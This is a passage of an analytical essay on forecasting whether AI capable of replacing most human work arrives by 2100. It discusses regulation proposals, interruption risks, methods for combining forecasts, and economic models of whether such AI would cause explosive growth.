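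Even a five-month delay would move at most about 0.3% of the arrivals in LEAP's distribution past 2100. The measures therefore hardly affect a forecast for the century, though they could still be worthwhile, since a few months might matter a great deal for safety.

### What the companies and their critics asked for

The proposals go further than the pauses, but most aim to slow AI development rather than stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, limits on the rate of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting, and hoped for "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. A two-year delay would take less than one percentage point off a 65% chance of arrival by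 2100.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a 60-to-90-day waiting period. The government could block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day. It would limit how far AI may surpass people, and the limits could be relaxed as safeguards improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they could reliably monitor a model before passing the first threshold. One measure of progress would be perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of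 text.

Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Even if that led to a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI capable of broad substitution could remain legal, because an AI that does accounts about as well as an ordinary accountant isn't far beyond human ability. The ban would prevent broad substitution only if governments set the limit very low, or if developers could never monitor models good enough to do most jobs.

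Lifland wants much more. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, longer than the American lead over China. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Even this proposal is for a long but conditional delay, and the table of delays shows that it would have to last several decades to prevent most arrivals this century.

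All of these were still proposals at the start of December 2026. Lotz reports that calls for restrictions are growing in Washington, where the balance of power is about to shift. The events of 2026 are a reason to expect more regulation and a longer wait than seemed likely a year earlier. They are a much weaker reason to expect a halt lasting until 2100, which few of the people involved have asked for.

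### War, catastrophe and lost investment

A war over Taiwan could destroy most of the world's advanced chip production within weeks. But in a discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum post *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one participant guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion would make transformative AGI by 2043 *more* likely. The participant put the chance higher for a war before about 2030 and near zero for one in 2041. War can speed up technology because governments spend heavily on it, but that spending takes time to have an effect.

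A deadline of 2100 leaves much more time to recover. Suppose it took 15 years to rebuild chip production elsewhere and return to the previous pace. Under LEAP's distribution, that delay would move 5% to 11% of arrivals past 2100, which would lower a starting estimate of 65% by three to seven percentage points. If such a war has a one-in-four chance of happening, the expected reduction is one or two points.

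A larger catastrophe, such as a full nuclear war or a pandemic much deadlier than any in modern history, could do lasting damage. Germany and Japan rebuilt their economies within about a decade of the Second World War, but they had help from countries that were still intact. Advanced chipmaking depends on specialised suppliers in many countries, so it might be one of the last industries to recover. A 0.1% annual chance of a catastrophe that ends advanced computing for the rest of the century would lower a 65% estimate to 63%. That rate is a guess, and someone who thinks nuclear war is likely and very hard to recover from would use a higher one.

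Investment in AI could collapse without any disaster. Funding fell sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, when results disappointed, and both times the field recovered. A crash today would involve far more money and might put investors off for a decade or longer. But to prevent AI that can broadly replace human workers from being built this century, it would have to keep companies and governments everywhere from trying again for most of the century, even as computation became cheaper. A long collapse would be more plausible if chips stopped getting cheaper, because each new attempt would cost as much as the last.

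### Choosing to keep people in work

Voters might decide that they want people to keep their jobs, whatever AI can do. They could require a human doctor, judge or teacher by law, or tax AI until employers preferred to hire people. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss possible rules, including a ban on using AI in courtrooms and hospitals without human supervision.

Most laws of this kind would limit only the use of AI that already exists, so they belong in the growth forecast. They could still prevent arrival indirectly by removing the reason to build the AI. A company won't spend billions on a robot nurse it can't sell, and it may be unable to train one if hospitals won't let the robot practise. A strict reading of copyright could have a similar effect by making training data unavailable or too expensive. But one large country with looser rules would restore much of the incentive. Such laws could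 prevent arrival only if almost every large economy protected most kinds of work, and kept doing so while an ageing population made workers scarcer.

### Which estimates need a correction

The HLMI forecasts and Cotra's 80% are both conditional on no major interruption to research, so an unconditional probability based on either should be lower.

The FAOL and LEAP questions don't include that assumption. Deducting the risk of a ban from LEAP's 80% would therefore count that risk twice for panellists who had already considered it. Some may not have, because people asked about technology often consider only technical obstacles.

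Assuming a 0.1% to 0.3% chance of a permanent halt each year seems defensible when adjusting a forecast that leaves out interruptions entirely. This lowers a 65% forecast by two to five percentage points, and long delays might lower it by another one or two.

The estimate of 60% to 67% needs less correction than that because it starts from the history of other ambitious technologies, whose developers also faced wars, hostile governments and lost funding. But that history includes few serious attempts at a worldwide ban, and the computing forecasts that raised the estimate assume that work continues. A deduction of two to four percentage points seems about right. It should be larger if the United States and China sign a treaty that limits AI to well below the level of human workers and places inspectors in each other's data centres, and if that treaty survives its first serious dispute.

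## Settling on one arrival probability

After working through the evidence, a forecaster has a starting probability from history, a few likelihood ratios, several expert forecasts and some deductions. People usually combine these into one number by multiplying the probabilities of everything that has to happen, or by averaging the estimates of several models. Each method has a typical error that can change the answer more than most of the evidence does.

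### Multiplying the conditions

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders list ten things that must happen by 2043, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities to get 0.4%. By transformative AGI they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which is stricter than broad substitution. Their list also requires enough chips and electricity to run it on a huge scale.

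| Condition | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, by 2043 | Illustrative values for broad substitution by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 95% |
| Running it costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 93% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Not required |
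| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 97% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 99% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 98% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 99% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 99% |
| **Product** | **0.4%** | **62%** |

The multiplication itself is sound. For any events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The problem with multiplying stage probabilities lies in the numbers people choose. *The multiple stage fallacy* presents Yudkowsky's complaint about the method, using an example from the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or 1.6% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but his chance on prediction markets was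 74%. Each stage Trump passed was evidence that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so the later probabilities should have been well above 50%.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk (2016) wants more examples before condemning the method. Businesses use it to estimate how many potential customers will buy something, and it works fairly well. But a business can measure how many people it loses at each stage, and nobody has such data for AGI.

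### Whether the ten factors are really conditional

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this problem. In the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, they explain that their 46% estimate for chips and power would be much lower if they hadn't assumed success on the earlier factors.

Some of the other numbers look less conditional. For depressions, the authors started from a historical rate that implies about a 10% chance of one in 20 years, then halved the effect because some depressions wouldn't cause enough delay. A commenter objects that a severe depression should be much less likely than in the past if AI is already doing a fifth of today's tasks and is about to do the rest. The authors reply that they can condition on the weaker AI that comes before AGI, but not on AGI speeding up construction of the factories needed to build it. This is fair for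 the first such system, though by the 2030s the weaker AI could already be doing much of the work.

Another commenter, in an exchange with Sanders, points out that the first five factors multiply to about 1%. If all five are that unlikely by 2043, then in the rare cases where they do happen, they will mostly happen just before the deadline, when little time remains for a war or a pandemic to derail anything. The authors answer that they estimated the technical factors as if nothing would derail progress. That makes the calculation coherent but lopsided, because events that could speed progress up, such as wartime spending, have no factor of their own.

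The derailment factors don't explain the result in any case. Setting all five of them to 100% raises it from 0.4% to only 1.1%.

### Other routes and small pessimism

A more damaging criticism in the same discussion is that many of the factors can make up for one another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a more capable AI can work with clumsier robots. The critic compares the method to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average, and answering 1/32 on the assumption that each of the five must be above its own average. The right answer is 1/2, since a high value for one can offset a low value for another. Using conditional probabilities doesn't fix this if a factor listed as essential is only helpful.

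The critic also thinks the list neglects the most important route, in which AI takes over research and then solves the remaining problems itself. The authors doubt that this would change much at first. They argue that millions of clever people could work on AI today but don't because companies won't pay for them, so human-level AI at human cost wouldn't remove the real limit. This is probably the main disagreement, and it matters much more for 2043 than for 2100, because researchers who get little help from AI would still have another 57 years after 2043.

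*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, an overcorrection in which someone makes an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. Four independent routes with a 30% chance each give a 76% chance that at least one works. But if all four need the same missing idea, the combined chance may be barely above 30%.

Even with a perfect list of factors, small errors in the estimates compound. Ten factors of 58% each would give the 0.4% in the table. At 79% each the product is 10%, at 95% it is 60%, and at 98% it is 82%. Few people can tell from introspection whether they are 95% or 98% sure of something. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that anyone who refuses to give probabilities that sound overconfident can make almost anything look impossible by adding stages.

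### What has changed since 2023

The strongest new evidence concerns algorithms and running costs. The best models reportedly complete software tasks that take a person a week. In the Remote Labor Index, the leading model's limit of $150 per project equals about $13 per hour that a professional spent on the median project, already below the $25 in the list. But the model failed on about 84% of the projects, so an employer who also paid for the failures could spend up to $950 per success. Computation for the largest training runs has also grown quickly, which is a reason to raise the factor for chips and power.

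There is less reason to change the factors for learning and robots, because models still mostly don't learn on the job and robots still do narrow work. The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic and the calls for new laws are reasons to lower the factors for regulation and AI-caused delay, though the pauses lasted only days or weeks.

If we raise the probabilities for algorithms to 75%, running costs to 50%, and chips and power to 70%, and leave the rest unchanged, the product for 2043 becomes 2.4%. That is six times the original figure but still far below what most forecasters would say, which suggests that the structure of the list affects the result more than any recent event does.

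### The same product for 2100

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also forecast a 41% probability by 2100, so anyone who cites them as extreme sceptics about AI this century has misread them. Most of the difference between that and their 0.4% forecast for 2043 comes from the extra 57 years.

The table's illustrative column leaves out the growth in chips and power, because a few working systems would count as arrival. The 90% for robots is slightly above the 85% used earlier, since AI that does *most* paid work might need only limited help from robots. Together, the five derailment factors lower the result by about five percentage points, in line with the earlier estimate for forecasts that ignore interruptions.

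The 62% is only as reliable as the nine factors multiplied to produce it. Lowering each factor by five percentage points, a change that would be hard to argue against in any single case, reduces the product to 38%. The list is useful for identifying a forecaster's worries but is a poor way to choose the final probability.

### Averaging the models

Suppose instead that we have three estimates for 2100: 20% from history, 78% from Cotra's computing model and 80% from the LEAP panel. The obvious way to combine them is to average them, which gives 59%.

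The usual alternative is to average the log odds, which here means multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root. The odds are 0.25, 3.55 and 4. Their product is 3.55, and its cube root is about 1.53, which corresponds to a probability of 60%. The choice of rule therefore hardly matters here, but it starts to matter when one estimate is extreme. The table shows this by combining different historical estimates with the same 78% and 80%.

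| Estimate from history | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 60% |
| 5% | 54% | 48% |
| 1% | 53% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 53% | 20% |
| 0% | 53% | 0% |

*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends averaging log odds by default, with exceptions. The argument for this is that someone who says 0.1% instead of 1% may know something, and averaging probabilities almost ignores the difference. Sanders objects that a single forecast of 0% drives the whole result to zero, however many others disagree.

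*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite, using the example of two experts who give 10% and 1%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%. If one expert is right and we have no idea which, each has a one-half chance of being right, so 5.5% is correct. Averaging log odds makes more sense when each expert has different information and neither is simply wrong. The models of AI's arrival are closer to the first case because they rest on incompatible assumptions about what limits progress, so averaging their probabilities seems better.

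Neither rule solves the more serious problem that the estimates aren't independent. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose record comes mostly from questions that settle within a year, published eight members' forecasts for AI that could pass as human before judges trying to unmask it. Their probabilities for 2100 ran from 67% to 93%, with an average of 81%, or 82% using log odds. The group reports that some members give substantial weight to Davidson's semi-informative priors and Laplace's law, so averaging its 81% with Davidson's 20% counts Davidson twice.

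For example, suppose a panel's own estimate is 80%, but it averages this with the 20% from history and the 78% from computing and publishes the result, 59%. If we then average 59% with the same 20% and 78%, we get 52%, and the panel's own knowledge has one ninth of the weight instead of one third.

Double counting causes larger errors when we update. Suppose computing trends have raised a forecaster's estimate from 20% to 50%, and she then hears that a panel is optimistic. If she gives that a likelihood ratio of 4, her estimate rises to 80%. But if the panellists are optimistic because of the same computing trends, she has learned almost nothing new and should stay near 50%.

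A panel's answer also depends on when it was asked. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how short forecasts spread in late 2024 and early 2025, became less common later in 2025, and returned in early 2026, while AI steadily became more useful. LEAP asked its panel in spring 2026, during the last of these shifts. The shifts affect the expected arrival year much more than the probability of arrival this century, but they are another reason to give any one panel limited weight.

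Finally, a prior is the starting point that we update with evidence. If we start at 20% based on history and the evidence justifies moving to 60%, the 60% already accounts for the prior, so averaging the two to get 40% discards half of the update.

### A full estimate

For these reasons, it seems best to start from the prior and update once for each new piece of information. We are estimating the probability that broad substitution arrives by 2100, under the working definition at the start. The table shows the change at each step and the resulting probability.

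| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior from history | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Computing trends (likelihood ratio) | 2 → 26% | 4 → 50% | 8 → 77% |
| What present systems add (likelihood ratio) | 1.5 → 35% | 1.75 → 64% | 2 → 87% |
| What panels add (likelihood ratio) | 1 → 35% | 1.1 → 66% | 1.2 → 89% |
| Chance that an impossibility argument is right | 5% → 33% | 3% → 64% | 1% → 88% |
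| Share of arrivals lost to bans, wars and other interruptions | 8% → 30% | 5% → 61% | 3% → 86% |

In the middle column, the prior gives odds of 1 to 4. The three ratios multiply to 7.7, so the odds become 1.925 to 1, or 66%. Multiplying 0.66 by 0.97 and 0.95 gives about 0.61. No input is accurate to a single percentage point, so the answer is **about 60%**.

The ratio of 2 for computing suits someone who expects chips to stop getting cheaper soon, and the ratio of 8 suits someone who mostly trusts the biological anchors, though moving from 20% to Cotra's 78% would take a ratio of 14. The ratios for present systems and panels are small because they count only the evidence these sources add to the earlier steps.

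The judgement about computing has the largest effect. Changing only that ratio moves the final probability between 45% and 73%, while changing only the prior moves it between 53% and 71%. The judgement about present systems moves it between 57% and 63%, and no other step moves it by more than about four points. The prior would matter most if we allowed a wider range for it. A prior of 7%, which is still within a factor of three of Davidson's best guess, lowers the final probability to 34%.

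For every input, the low column uses an estimate that lowers the total and the high column uses one that raises it, so 30% to 86% is too wide a range for someone who considers each input separately. A range of 45% to 75% is more realistic. Readers who disagree with one input can replace it and recalculate the column.

### Checking the answer

If arrivals follow LEAP's dates, a 60% probability by 2100 implies 15% by 2039, about 20% by 2043, 30% by 2050 and 45% by 2065. The 2043 figure is roughly 50 times Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4%. Their requirement for chips and power explains little of the gap, because dropping it only raises their estimate to 0.9%. Someone who accepts both their estimate for 2043 and a 60% forecast for 2100 has to place nearly all of that 60% in the second half of the century.

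It also helps to ask how likely the AI would be to arrive by 2100 if it hadn't arrived by 2050. Forecasts of 30% by 2050 and 60% by 2100 imply a 43% chance (0.30/0.70). One member of Samotsvety gave 75% and 78% for those dates, which implies 12%. Another gave 58% and 93%, which implies 83%. The lower figure makes sense if failure by 2050 would mean that there was a deep obstacle or that a catastrophe had ended research, and the higher one if it would only mean that the work was slower than expected. Forecasters who can't say which of these they expect probably haven't thought about the later date.

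Stricter definitions should get lower probabilities, so forecasts for milestones stricter than broad substitution should fall below the 60% estimated here. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) does, at a little under 50%, but the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a little under 80%. The HLMI forecast assumes no major disruption to science, but this explains little of the gap, because the estimate here is only 64% before the deduction for interruptions. Respondents may have read "every task" loosely, but then they were forecasting something close to broad substitution and still said nearly 80%. Anyone who settles on 60% is therefore less confident than the researchers who answered the HLMI question.

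The remaining 40% has to cover both arrival after 2100 and no arrival ever. If the chance of "never" is 15%, for example, 25% is left for later centuries. Two of the eight Samotsvety forecasters put the chance that AGI ever arrives at only 80% to 90%, because a catastrophe might end civilisation first. They therefore gave no year by which AGI would be 90% likely. The group's average for that year, 2164, includes only the other six forecasters, so it makes the group look more confident than it was.

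To give a forecast above 95%, a forecaster would have to be about 99% sure of everything except impossibility and interruptions, because even the high column's small allowances for those two limit the answer to 96%. Getting to 99% from 20% takes evidence about 370 times as likely if the AI arrives this century as if it doesn't, compared with 7.7 times in the middle column. AI that held ordinary jobs in many professions for years, together with robots that did the same for manual work, might be enough. By then, little time would be left for a ban or a war to prevent arrival, so those allowances would shrink too.

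To get below 20% with the middle column's prior and deductions, the three ratios would have to multiply to no more than about 1.1. The forecaster would have to believe that the growth in computing, and everything AI has learned to do since 2020, is almost no evidence about whether it will ever do most jobs. A forecaster who keeps the middle ratios and lowers only the prior would need a prior of about 3.5% to bring the answer down to 20%. Even 5%, the lowest of Davidson's estimates for 2100, leads to 27%.

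## What growth to expect if such AI is built

The chance that such AI is built is about 60%, but estimates of the chance that explosive growth would follow range from 10% to 65%, even among people who assume much the same kind of AI. The higher estimates rely on standard models of economic growth, in which a limited supply of workers keeps growth slow. Sceptics doubt that AI would remove that limit throughout the economy, or do so quickly.

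### Why labour is special

Economists call an input accumulable if people can get more of it by reinvesting what the economy produces. Machines, buildings and computers are accumulable, but labour isn't, because no amount of investment makes the population grow by more than a few per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that labour is unusual because it is a main driver of output that can't be increased by reinvestment.

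Davidson imagines someone making a billion excellent laptops and giving them to the workers who would benefit most. Output would rise, but after ten billion laptops, another billion would make little difference because there aren't enough people to use them. If the manufacturer could also make AI that does anything a person can do with a laptop, each new laptop could come with an AI worker to use it.

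Erdil and Besiroglu accept that a typical new technology, such as a working fusion reactor, has little chance of causing explosive growth. They make an exception for AI because it would turn labour into something that investment can increase. Earlier inventions didn't do this, which may explain why electricity and computers transformed daily life while US output per head kept growing at about 2% a year.

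For most of history, the number of workers grew with output. In the feedback loop that Davidson describes, new ideas such as better farming methods fed more people, who had more ideas. If it takes 100 ideas to double the population, a small population might need 3,000 years to find them, while successively larger ones might need 1,000 and then 300. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier, and growth there has been roughly steady since 1900. AI could restore the loop, because new ideas would pay for more AI workers, which would produce more ideas.

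Some evidence supports this account of history. Davidson cites a comparison of five regions that were isolated from one another, whose ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. But five regions are a small sample, and premodern data are poor. Many economists instead explain the Industrial Revolution by a one-off change, such as a move to production that needed less land. If they are right, history gives less reason to expect AI to speed up growth.

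### When growth feeds on itself

Erdil and Besiroglu turn the feedback loop into a simple model:

Y = A × K^β

Y is output, A is the level of technology and K is everything that investment can increase, which now includes AI workers. The exponent β measures how much output rises when K does. If a firm can copy a factory along with everyone in it, doubling K doubles output and β is 1. Shortages of land or energy would lower β.

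Technology improves through research, but ideas get harder to find. The model represents this as

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is investment in research, λ measures how much extra research helps and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the long run, raising research investment by 1% raises technology by λ/φ per cent. Doubling all the inputs therefore multiplies output by 2^(β + λ/φ). If that exponent is above 1, output more than doubles, which leaves more to reinvest, and growth keeps accelerating.

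The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated λ/φ at about 0.32 for the US economy, so growth accelerates if β is above 0.68. Without AI workers, K is only machines and buildings, for which β is roughly 0.3. The exponent is then 0.62, so investment alone can't accelerate growth. If AI workers raise β to 1, the exponent is 1.32, and each doubling of inputs multiplies output by 2.5.

Inputs that nobody can increase might keep β below 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu first estimate this risk from history. After farming began, growth sped up by about one and a half orders of magnitude before slow population growth became a limit. Under the time-invariant form of Laplace's rule, this gives a 40% chance of meeting another such limit before growth speeds up tenfold again. They then lower this figure because estimates of β for labour and capital together are well above 0.68, and land and energy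 are still plentiful. The Earth receives about 1,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people use, and people have built on only about 1.5% of the habitable land. Even if nobody learned to use land more efficiently, output could grow nearly a hundredfold, which would take 16 to 18 years at 30% a year.

Growth accelerates only if β is above 0.68, but a value just above that would not guarantee explosive growth this century. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the acceleration may take many decades if feedback is only slightly stronger than it needs to be. Reaching 30% growth by 2100 therefore probably requires a larger β.

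### How quickly AI workers could multiply

Explosive growth might not need better technology. In another of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, technology stands still and the economy simply builds more AI workers and the equipment they use:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

L is now the number of workers, human or AI, and K is ordinary capital. If the economy invests a share s of its output, and an AI that does one person's work costs c dollars, growth exceeds 30% a year when

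c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

They estimate c from the human brain. At 2023 prices, about $15,000 of chips and electricity would supply 10^15 FLOP per second, a central estimate of the brain's computing speed. The condition then requires s to be at least 0.2. Western countries have often saved that much, and several in East Asia have saved far more.

Growth in this model is proportional to the savings rate, s, and to c^(−0.7), where c is the cost of an AI worker. If matching the brain takes 10^16 FLOP per second, c is $150,000, and growth would be about 6% a year at a savings rate of 20%. To grow by about 30% a year, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. But if chip prices halve every 2.5 years, the same worker would cost $15,000 after a little over eight years, and a savings rate of 20% would then be enough for growth of about 30%.

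The $15,000 also excludes the cost of robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial welding robots that cost about $100,000 each. If every AI worker needed one, the required savings rate would rise to 83%. That is probably too pessimistic, because much work needs no robot and a robot can work three shifts a day, but cheap computation alone may still not be enough. The model also leaves out the increase in chip prices that a rush to build AI workers would cause.

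Another objection is that a larger workforce doesn't necessarily make anyone richer. When the human population doubles, output can double without any rise in income per head, because the additional people consume the additional output. AI workers don't buy haircuts or houses, so people who already have the basics would have to value the extra output. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone to the living standards of their country's wealthiest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology. This seems right for poor and middle-income people, who make up most of the world's population.

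### When some tasks still need people

Broad substitution only requires AI to do most paid tasks, so people might still have to do some. How much this affects growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest tasks limit output.

Erdil and Besiroglu assume that AI does practically unlimited amounts of some tasks and that a fraction f remains. Output then rises by a factor of

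f^((1 − ρ)/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose f is 10% and σ is 0.5, so ρ is −1. The exponent is then −2, and output rises by a factor of 0.1^(−2), or 100. One factor of ten comes from moving all the people and equipment to the remaining tenth of tasks, which then get ten times as much of both. The other comes from no longer being short of anything that machines now do.

A hundredfold rise is a one-off gain, and its effect on growth depends on how long the rise takes. Over ten years it would mean growth of 58% a year, over 50 years 10%, and over the 74 years to 2100 6%. The formula also overstates the gain if AI is scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million AI workers. They consider the argument based on this formula the weakest of their three, because nobody knows f and the change could be slow.

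### Why past automation did not speed up growth

Machines have been taking over tasks for centuries without causing explosive growth. Clancy explains why with a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose inventing enough to sustain 2% growth requires people to complete a huge number of different tasks, and each task takes 1% more hours every year because innovation keeps getting harder. If machines take over half the tasks, progress still depends on people finishing the other half, even if the machines do their share instantly. Once the displaced workers retrain, twice as many people do the remaining tasks, so progress is only twice as fast.

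If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, this frees 1% of the workforce, which is just enough to supply the extra hours, and growth stays at 2%. Growth becomes explosive in this model only if automation gets much faster or machines take over every task.

Growth depends greatly on whether the 1% refers to the tasks people still do or to the original list. With σ at 0.5, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives steady growth of 2% if machines take over 1% of the *remaining* tasks each year. But at that pace people would still be doing nearly half of today's tasks in 2100. If machines instead take over 1% of the *original* list each year, growth starts at 2%, reaches 4% when half the list is left, and passes 30% in the year the share left falls from 8% to 7%.

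Clancy's steady-growth scenario therefore requires machines to take over work slowly even after capable AI exists, which he thinks is likely. Machines took over work from dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human calculators, and the freed workers moved to other jobs. Rising wages gave firms more reason to automate the remaining work, and research spending rose, yet growth remained steady. Besiroglu replies that each of those machines did a small part of production, and that engineers had to redesign the surrounding work every time. AI with general abilities could take over many tasks at once, and companies can improve it by buying more computation.

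Besiroglu's reply is a good reason to expect faster automation, but it is a prediction about AI that no one has yet seen come true. Clancy points out that the computation used to train AI had grown 100-million-fold in the decade before their debate without any effect on economic growth. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because AI in that decade could do very little paid work.

### Weak links

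The most detailed recent case for slow growth comes from economists who study weak links, the tasks that limit output because nobody can yet do more of them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. He thinks AI may well speed up growth, but only after machines take over the vast majority of these weak-link tasks.

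*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much US output would rise if part of the economy became infinitely productive. It assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, which means that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Software accounts for about 2% of output, and making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1%. Half of all labour accounts for about a third of the economy, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by only 18%.

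Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives much larger gains than Jones and Tonetti's 18%, partly because Jones and Tonetti assume that workers whose tasks disappear don't move to other tasks. The models are otherwise of the same kind, and allowing people and equipment to move raises the 18% to nearly 80%. The table shows the factor by which output rises when machines do unlimited amounts of every automated task.

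| Share of tasks not automated | σ = 0.5, freed inputs move | σ = 0.3, freed inputs move | σ = 0.3, freed inputs don't move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 16 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 100 | 27 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 400 | 72 | 3.6 |

Erdil and Besiroglu take σ from studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the US, which plausibly put it between 0.45 and 0.87. Jones and Tonetti use a lower value. In their model, firms can give more tasks to machines when wages rise, so capital replaces labour across the economy more easily than one task replaces another. This suggests that their lower value may be the better choice. But even with σ at 0.3, automating 90% of tasks raises output 27-fold once people and equipment are reallocated. If that took a decade, growth would average 39% a year.

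In their full model, where workers do move, growth is slow mainly because automation is slow. They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and that growth would have been far lower if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. When they assume AI continues this pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would be if growth stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and keeps accelerating without limit, so that incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, which is impossible in a real economy.

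These results are preliminary, and the automation rates come from asking ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". More important here, the slow path doesn't assume that broad substitution has happened. In their main version, some tasks always need people, though the share of such tasks keeps shrinking. The same model gives explosive growth when machines can do everything, but if automation follows its historical pattern, that comes long after 2075. Much of their pessimism is therefore about when full automation arrives, and anyone who has already included that in the arrival probability would count it twice by including it here.

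Other economists think fast enough automation could overcome the weak links. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models AI that speeds up research in several sectors, while the extra output funds more research. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. World Commerce Review agrees with Jones and Tonetti that bottlenecks would make each additional AI worker less useful, but argues that automating new tasks quickly enough could offset this. It also describes a model that assumes tasks can replace one another well enough to rule out such bottlenecks, so explosive growth in that model doesn't answer the weak-link argument.

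Both sides largely agree on how growth works but disagree about how quickly the last human tasks would be automated. Those tasks would become increasingly profitable to automate, which supports Erdil and Besiroglu's view. But they would probably be last because they are hard to automate or because the law reserves them for people.

### Many small obstacles

Clancy expects many small bottlenecks, rather than any single one, to prevent explosive growth. Crops take a season to grow, and diseases progress at their own pace during a drug trial. An AI may learn a job no faster than a human apprentice if it can gain experience only as fast as the work gets done. People have limited time to watch films. Some industries may lack a rare metal, and others need planning permission or a licence. In politics and advertising, one side's AI may merely cancel out the other's.

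He also argues that whatever AI does easily will become cheap. If people don't want much more of it, it will shrink as a share of the economy, and the slow sectors will determine overall growth.

Besiroglu thinks that a thousandfold increase in research effort would shorten many of the delays. An engineering team could launch a hundred rocket designs at once instead of waiting for the result of each launch before building the next. Simulations could replace some experiments, and better design could get more information from the rest. He argues that a raw material could hold back the whole economy only if it were vital and very hard to replace, and its supply could not be increased even tenfold. Clancy fairly calls many of these replies speculative, but so is his own list of obstacles. Neither estimates what share of the economy the obstacles cover or how long they would last.

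That share and σ largely determine how much output grows. Erdil and Besiroglu test the case in which people insist on having human teachers, therapists or performers. If this reserves 25% of tasks for people and σ is one third, fully automating the rest multiplies output by eight. Spread over a decade, that is growth of 23% a year, close to the 30% that counts as explosive. They consider 5% to 10% of tasks and a σ of 0.7 more realistic, which would allow output to rise a thousandfold or more. The same arithmetic applies if AI is too unreliable to work without supervision. Requiring a person to approve every important decision could also reserve a quarter of tasks for people, even if AI could make those decisions well.

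Laws could have a similar effect while they lasted. A hospital that must have a doctor sign every prescription can see only as many patients as its doctors have time for. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the potential profits to weaken such rules, as well as outright bans. But voters often protect jobs at considerable cost, and a few decades of protection would keep growth below 30% for much of the century.

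### The beliefs that result

Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%, but ended the debate by saying that anything from 25% to 75% would strike a reasonable balance. Clancy put it at 10% to 20%, mostly for growth near the low end of what counts as explosive. Davidson puts it above one third, and also gives at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will be doubling only about every 50 years.

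Erdil and Besiroglu think that explosive growth is "about as likely as not" if AI automates nearly everything, and that any probability below 20% is unreasonably low. Most of Clancy's range is therefore too low by their standard. But they define explosive growth as world output growing by 30% in a single year, while the debate was about growth of roughly 20% a year for a decade.

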